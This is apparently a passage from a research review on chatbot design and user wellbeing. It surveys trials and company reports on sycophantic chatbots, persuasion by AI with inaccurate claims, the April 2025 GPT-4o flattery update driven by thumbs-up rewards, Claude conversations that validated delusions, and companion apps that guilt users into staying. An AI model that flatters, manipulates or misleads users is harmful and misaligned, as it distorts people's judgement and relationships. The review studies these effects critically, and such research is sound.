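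Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of this. People's likes and reposts fitted their values well, but people often reply to posts to argue, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies the researchers recorded from 149 people were replies. If the explanation is right, a company could make its feed fit people's values better by changing which actions it counts, without asking them anything.

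### Whether the plan or the evening is right

Someone who plans to watch YouTube for half an hour and watches for two hours may still have had a good evening, since people sometimes use an app to lose track of time. In the 2020 experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phone the right amount. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, surveyed 120 users and found that recommendations and autoplay were the main things that made them feel less in control. But in design sessions, 13 users wanted control when they had a specific aim, such as cooking a recipe, and preferred to let the app take over when they wanted to relax.

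A self-set limit shows that a person's plans and later choices conflict. Allcott and colleagues assume in their model that the plan is right, since they count any extra attraction felt in the moment as temptation. The same 22 minutes a day would also fit with people planning too strictly because, at breakfast, they don't feel how tired they will be at ten at night. The heroin patients who had just taken their medication similarly misjudged how much they would want the next dose.

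Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a philosophical reason to side with the plan. He follows Harry Frankfurt in arguing that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, even if those desires often lose. This favours the person who sets the limit, provided the plan is really theirs. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but does not endorse that wish. Similarly, someone could set a limit on Instagram out of guilt after reading about the harms of screen time, without ever asking whether their own use harms them.

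How people felt after using their limits is better evidence than their decision to set them. After using the feature for three weeks, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for another three. Access to it also made people more likely to say that their phone improved their lives. The benefits were greatest for those who had most wanted to cut down at the start, as one would expect if their plans reflected a real problem. However, the limits had no clear effect on happiness or life satisfaction, and participants could easily have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The average valuation of 20 cents a day suggests that the typical participant considered the problem real but small, although 20% would give up more than $10 for the three weeks.

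Asking people while they are on their phones avoids relying on a plan made the day before. In Zheng and Choe's *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), 37 people rated whether they should stop or continue up to 16 times a day for at least two weeks, and an app recorded how much longer they used their phones. The gap between what people said and what they did varied with the time of day and the app they were using, so a daily limit on total screen time would miss much of it. The study can't show how common the problem is, because all the participants had said they wanted to cut down, and Zheng and Choe excluded five people who nearly always answered "continue". The word "should" may also have prompted some people to report what they thought they ought to do rather than what they wanted.

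The limits that people could override after a delay offer another way to compare what people plan to do with what they choose in the moment. Someone who has to wait two minutes after reaching their Instagram limit decides when the urge may have weakened, but still knows how their evening is going. Allcott and Gentzkow are now analysing these delays with other colleagues. If most people stop asking for more time when they have to wait, that would suggest a passing urge was driving them. If they wait and then keep using the app, it would be harder to argue that they don't really want to.

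## Randomised trials of chatbots that flatter, befriend or persuade

Chatbots are easier to experiment on than Instagram. The economists who paid people to use Instagram less couldn't change how it worked, but a few lines of instructions can make the same chatbot model flatter users or criticise them. If researchers randomly assign people to one version or the other, any later difference between the groups should come from the chatbot rather than from the kind of person who seeks flattery. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a system's tendency to flatter or agree with users when this isn't warranted.

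### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They took 2,000 prompts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where other users had judged that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. They also approved of 47% of the actions in a set of statements about lying, forgery and other harmful behaviour.

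The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, is best read as a gap of 49 percentage points. No ratio can be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero by design, and 49 points is the average gap across the three sets of prompts. In the third set, which consisted of ordinary requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%. These rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which appear to make up about 70% of a typical model's answers to ordinary requests.

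Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a single reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a disapproving model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the flattered group's average minus the other group's, with the percentage difference in brackets.

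| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vignette experiment | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Second vignette experiment | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people had already formed a view of their own quarrel. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

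Yet people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the first vignette experiment, they also trusted the flattering model more and were about 13% more inclined to consult it again. In the second vignette experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery affected their view of the conflict just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

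In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. Someone who had blamed herself too much for a friend's bad temper could reasonably come away feeling more in the right. The vignettes avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged the case, but the participants had no relationship to lose.

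The experiments also lacked a neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering and neutral versions of GPT-4o in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. For the neutral version, the model answered normally, and a second pass removed any validating language. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues asked different questions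 from Cheng's team, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that Cheng's comparison with a critical chatbot made the effect of flattery look larger.

Their main trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had none. The suggested topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do harm.

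Only one of the trial's four main outcomes changed. People were generally more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering version than with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no effect on how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

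The paper's title refers to two further results. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected that it would take slightly more effort for a friend or relative to understand them. In the three-week trial, users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups in the trial spent equal amounts of time with others, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, one of many in the trial. These results are weak evidence that being understood without effort makes friends seem like hard work, though the idea is plausible.

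Throughout the three weeks, people found the flattering version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. They also increasingly felt that it understood them.

Another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, taking three turns with each, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that their chosen version understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. It is reasonable to want comfort after a bad day, but a record of the choice doesn't show that comfort was the reason. A company that gave everyone the most popular version would also flatter the 45% who preferred one of the others.

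### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default behaviour of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with three versions given different instructions. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly flattering and one to be strongly flattering. On ordinary knowledge questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%. They then tested the models on questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, the mildly flattering version 45% and the strongly flattering version 9%.

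Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of these versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version about 0.8 points lower than the default for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap.

However, the people giving the ratings never saw the accuracy test, and the policy questions had no agreed answers. Naveed and Fain say that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. Their instructions also changed the model's tone along with how much it agreed, so people may have objected to how the model disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could fix the problem by training an accurate model to disagree more politely.

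People became less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the default. Some loss of confidence may be healthy on questions where reasonable people differ, but users might not like it. Which version people used made no detectable difference to how often they changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the version again made no detectable difference to the quality of the final drafts, though the emails may have been too easy to reveal one.

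Neither flattering version got higher ratings than the default, which already agreed with users a great deal. Making a chatbot more ingratiating seems to stop increasing its appeal at some point, and another trial tested directly for that point.

### Five degrees of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary a chatbot's friendliness in even steps, as a drug trial varies the dose. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta whose internal workings researchers can alter.

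Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another such list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies, one written to build a relationship with the user and the other to avoid doing so. Adding the vector to the numbers at one of the middle layers made the model more likely to build a relationship, and subtracting it made the model more likely to avoid one. They produced five versions of the model by multiplying the vector by 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 before adding it. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

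Written instructions could have produced similar characters, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions. When the researchers simulated users asking a chatbot to act more like a friend or more like a tool, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of friendliness. The steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point, though the researchers used stronger steering in this test than in the trial.

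The vector that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic in the researchers' tests, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% of those who started were still taking part at the end. The trial randomly assigned half of them to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to discuss British policy. Separately, it gave a random half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had only one session and answered questions again a month later. Most of the results compare the two friendly versions with the two cold ones.

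In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Engagement ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the friendly versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so the cold versions accounted for slightly more than half of the change. People didn't find the friendly versions more helpful, and this didn't change over the month.

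People found the half-strength friendly version the most engaging, felt most attached to it, and were most interested in AI companionship after using it. They liked the full-strength version less, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They also had an AI judge score the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama steered at a strength of about 0.28, which is between the unsteered and half-strength versions.

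Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations with the AI were over for the week. Over the month, users of the friendly versions reported about six points more sadness than users of the cold ones. This sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the friendly ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the question had a different meaning because the conversations were ending for good. People also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and this decline was faster with the friendlier versions.

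At the end, users of the friendly versions rated their chances of seeking AI companionship in future about six points higher than users of the cold ones did, after adjusting for their initial answers. Among people who had only one session, friendliness made no detectable difference a month later. Repeated use therefore seems necessary to create this demand.

The friendly versions did not improve wellbeing. On questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the average difference between friendly and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations. There was no clear difference in loneliness or social connection either. People felt slightly happier right after talking to a friendly version, but this effect shrank over the month.

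The topic of conversation mattered a little more than the AI's friendliness. People who discussed personal and emotional matters relied more on the AI than those who discussed policy, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed. Talking to a chatbot about personal troubles therefore probably did no harm in itself, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies.

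### How close this comes to addiction

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using the distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research. They treat ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was as liking, and sadness at parting as wanting. But a person can be sad to leave a pleasant colleague without feeling any drive to seek him out. Participants also earned £12 an hour to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have used it more than they meant to, as the phone experiments could.

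In the trial's one test of behaviour, people could spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The half-strength friendly version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got many, so the friendly and cold versions didn't differ clearly overall.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would have shown this combination if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share was lower because wanting and liking tended to move together.

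Comparing the randomised groups gives better evidence that friendliness makes wanting and liking diverge. For every 23 people who used a friendly version rather than a cold one, about one more person wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when people who discussed emotional matters with a friendly version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

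These effects fall far short of clinical addiction. Kirk and colleagues point out that larger doses of an addictive drug usually deepen dependence, whereas the friendliest chatbot put people off. The average participant suffered no measurable harm, and most differences were only a few points out of 100. But an average across the general population can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people, and a trial of this size and length could easily miss it.

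### Changing people's minds

Chatbots can also change people's opinions on subjects unrelated to the chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about a political issue, for an average of nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

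Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6, more than any other strategy, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in the conversation.

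The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion, rather than how highly they would rate it. When openly available models generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the highest-scoring one, they became 2.3 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy more. With it, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

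*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than that.

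To find out why, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent a further eight hours studying their earlier defeats. Since speed and length changed along with the number of claims, this test alone can't show which mattered most. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

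In another experiment, people talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that used to collect for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The people who had donated more after talking to the AI were no more generous when asked again about four and a half months later.

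AI can also influence opinions without arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, offers an explanation, though its method can't establish cause. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they considered. For example, a writer might accept a fair point about teenage loneliness and never get round to her own thought that Facebook keeps her in touch with her sister abroad.

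### Reasons and manipulation

A voter who changes her mind after learning a relevant fact has not been wronged. At first sight, an AI that persuades her with facts isn't manipulating her, because it doesn't exploit any weakness in her judgement. When Hackenburg's team told a model to make up information in the 2025 trials, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The 2026 study is less reassuring, because people who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so people can believe false ones without necessarily having judged badly. Whether what they come to believe is true therefore depends on whoever builds and instructs the model.

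Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add some weight to the argument. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. People persuaded in the first two ways are weighing reasons, but the third is a weakness that a persuader could exploit by piling up trivial points. The experiments don't distinguish it from the other two. Replacing half of a model's claims with true but irrelevant ones would help to test for it, since irrelevant claims should persuade only people who are swayed by the number of claims.

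The fading of the effects doesn't settle the matter, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

The writing assistant is harder to classify. Writers judged each idea before accepting it, so no single suggestion exploited a weakness. The influence came from the selection of ideas, which writers couldn't see. A human advocate also selects his points, but listeners normally know whose side he is on and can look for the other side's case. Some accounts of manipulation require the influence to be hidden. On those accounts, disclosing the assistant's slant would bring it much closer to acceptable persuasion.

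The case that flattery works by giving people reasons is weaker. People often ask for advice because they want an outside view, but Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models were only echoing them. Flattery also had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Part of its effect therefore depends on people misjudging what kind of advice they are getting. This counts as manipulation on accounts that don't require intent, and training on approval can encourage it even if no developer planned it.

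### When to ask for the rating

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's first ratings of a friendly chatbot, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much they will approve of it later. In their trial, the friendly versions' advantage on the first day was nearly three times their advantage after a month. They were still ahead at the end, so a developer choosing on friendliness alone would have picked the same chatbot at either time. Timing could change the choice if a colder chatbot earned six extra points for better answers. It would lose to the friendly one on the first day, by 11 points to six, but win by the twentieth session, by six to four. In the 2026 study, political opinions measured straight after a conversation overstated the lasting change even more, by a factor of nearly seven.

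Asking again later would do less to correct for flattery. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people still rated the flattering adviser as more helpful after three weeks. People can tire of a friendly manner, but someone whose adviser keeps taking her side may never discover that its advice was bad. If the chatbot tells her that her sister is being unreasonable, and she doesn't apologise and they stop speaking, she has no particular reason to blame the chatbot. To judge the advice, a developer would need to know how the quarrel turned out, and preferably what the sister thought of it.

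## Observation of chatbots in public use

Outside a trial, people choose for themselves which chatbot to use and for how long, and nobody pays them to come back. Records of this ordinary use also cover so many conversations that researchers can find harms in them too rare to show up among 2,000 volunteers. But usually only the company that runs a chatbot can see these records, and a chatbot's heaviest users may have differed from other people before they started using it.

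### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

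In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

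Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one on the main signal, but two points higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, although nobody has decided that flattery is good. Neither account gives the real weights or the results of retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven.

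Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance because the model had been trained partly to win approval, and OpenAI's A/B tests also measure approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how people use the model.

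Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that this one felt slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly call it sycophantic. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions justified holding back a model that had done well on everything else, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good. That is probably sensible, though we can't tell from the accounts how often testers had felt the same about models that turned out fine.

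User feedback contributed to the mistake, but feedback after the release was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. A thumbs-up usually rates a single reply, and a user may enjoy being told that an idea is brilliant before noticing that the chatbot says this about all of their ideas. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in future, though people in the three-week trial of flattery still rated the flattering adviser as more helpful at the end.

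Restoring the earlier version may not have removed the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe.

### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. It later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, and people protested again. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists reduced sycophancy and less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, so some people may have been asking for the behaviour OpenAI had tried to remove.

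The protesters could have included a novelist who had spent a year learning to get good dialogue out of GPT-4o and a widower who talked to it every night. The novelist would have lost a tool that suited her work, and the widower would have lost company. His loss would be real even if he had become dependent on the chatbot, and the dependence can be the reason such a loss is so painful. Parkinson's patients who had withdrawal symptoms after reducing their medication also suffered, but their suffering didn't mean that their compulsive gambling had been good for them.

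De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, mention an earlier case in which users described something like grief after the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. They take this as a sign of deep emotional bonds. It may well be, but people also form deep bonds with partners who are bad for them, so the grief doesn't show whether Replika was good for its users.

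Willingness to pay for GPT-4o doesn't settle the question, since people also pay for heroin. The protests don't show how many people were attached to the model, because users who didn't mind the change had no reason to complain. It would help to know whether the widower had been trying to talk to GPT-4o less before it disappeared, and how he was living two months later. If he was seeing more of his friends and was glad the model had gone, it had probably been getting in his way, but if he was just lonelier, it had probably been doing him some good. Protests on the first day aren't enough to distinguish these cases, and they may exaggerate the loss, since people who stayed off Facebook for a month then asked for less money to keep doing so than they had at first.

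### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

OpenAI had studied attachment to ChatGPT before these protests. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the idea aside until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

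A later post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

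The true number could be far from this, because an automated system has to pick out a few people among a great many. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are unhealthily attached, and the system correctly flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, that adds 999 people. The estimate would then be about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, and more than half of those flagged would not be unhealthily attached. OpenAI warns about this problem and says that its estimates may change materially. The estimate could also be too low, because people may not mention signs of attachment in their chats, such as cancelling dinner with a brother to talk to ChatGPT.

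OpenAI also reported that an update on 3 October made ChatGPT respond better to people who seemed reliant on it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the updated model 0.976 out of 1 on a test of such conversations, up from 0.507 for the August version. OpenAI wrote the test and the policy behind it, and AI models graded the answers. OpenAI also built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was likely to score poorly.

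The clinicians OpenAI consulted found a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in challenging conversations of this kind. This doesn't contradict the automated scores, in which failures fell from 49% to 2%, because those compared the new model with a different older one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the same MIT lab found the new model much better in simulated mental health crises, but that it still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots. All of these tests judged the model's answers, and better answers don't necessarily make people less attached to it.

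### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for a broader kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from about a week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for conversations that could distort someone's picture of reality, replace the person's values with the AI's, or lead the person to act against their own values, which they call disempowerment potential. To protect privacy, they had one AI model filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rate the rest from "none" to "severe".

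Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, for example, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude agreed over dozens of exchanges that the person was the target of an organised conspiracy. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but under 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

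These percentages measure risk, and some of the conversations they count may have helped people. A woman might describe being hit by her partner and ask whether this is abuse. If Claude says yes and tells her to leave, it has given a firm moral verdict on someone it has never met, which is one of the behaviours the researchers looked for, but she may badly need to hear it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else's judgement isn't harmful in itself.

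The ratings are also less exact than they look from the decimal places. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but there are only four levels. A system that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. A one-level difference can also decide whether a conversation counts as moderate and is therefore included in the 8%. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to the second model. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise measurements.

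Harm seemed to have already happened in a few of the 1.5 million conversations. In about 700 (0.048%), people appeared to have adopted a false belief. Most went on believing it, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In about 270 (0.018%), people had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say that they regretted it, that it hadn't sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. These remarks come from summaries by an AI model, which was told to illustrate what people said without repeating their exact words. The count leaves out anyone who regretted a message but didn't return to the same conversation.

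Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own.

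The low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected, because the AI used expressions of regret as one sign for identifying them. Still, people can only give a conversation a low rating for misleading them once they realise that it has. Someone who still believes that his neighbours are spying on him has reason to be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. His approval is sincere and would probably be just as high if a developer asked again a week later, which fits the definition of capture.

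The comparison can't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer, and people who come for reassurance may rate generously whatever they are told. Differences between topics don't seem to explain the result, since Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain. But most people never rate a conversation, and the mix of people who do may change over time. Rates of disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. One possible reason is that Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations became a larger share of the sample.

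Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as likely to encourage deference as answers picked at random. So the reward model didn't favour such answers, as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings tended to, but it didn't select against them either.

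### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate a person, chat briefly with six popular companion apps and say goodbye, 200 times per app. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes these as real farewells. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used what the researchers call emotional manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a mental wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies.

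The 37.4% figure is a share of goodbyes, and many people leave without saying one. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, though the share exceeded half among some of the longest chats. It is also unclear who is responsible for the tactics. Companies may have written them into the chatbots' instructions, or training for engagement may have produced them. On Character.ai and similar apps, people talk to a wide range of invented characters, so a possessive reply may simply be in character.

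To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and say goodbye to it. The companion answered with one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps or with a neutral one, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies or a slightly different neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives averages.

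| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim, that manipulation increases engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, refers to the rise from 0.2 messages to 3.6. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer than the neutral one. Some of that extra time is ordinary conversation. When somebody says they have one more thing to tell you, you ask what it is and they answer. The participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, so they may not have wanted to leave.

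People sent more messages out of anger after each of the five manipulative replies, and also out of curiosity when the chatbot promised one more thing. Guilt did not explain why they stayed, even when the chatbot begged. Some stayed to tell the chatbot off, and others to be polite. Among 250 people who wrote at least one more message, about three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, a chatbot's promise of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make people expect to enjoy the conversation more. This is a mild version of the gap between wanting and liking. The promise worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

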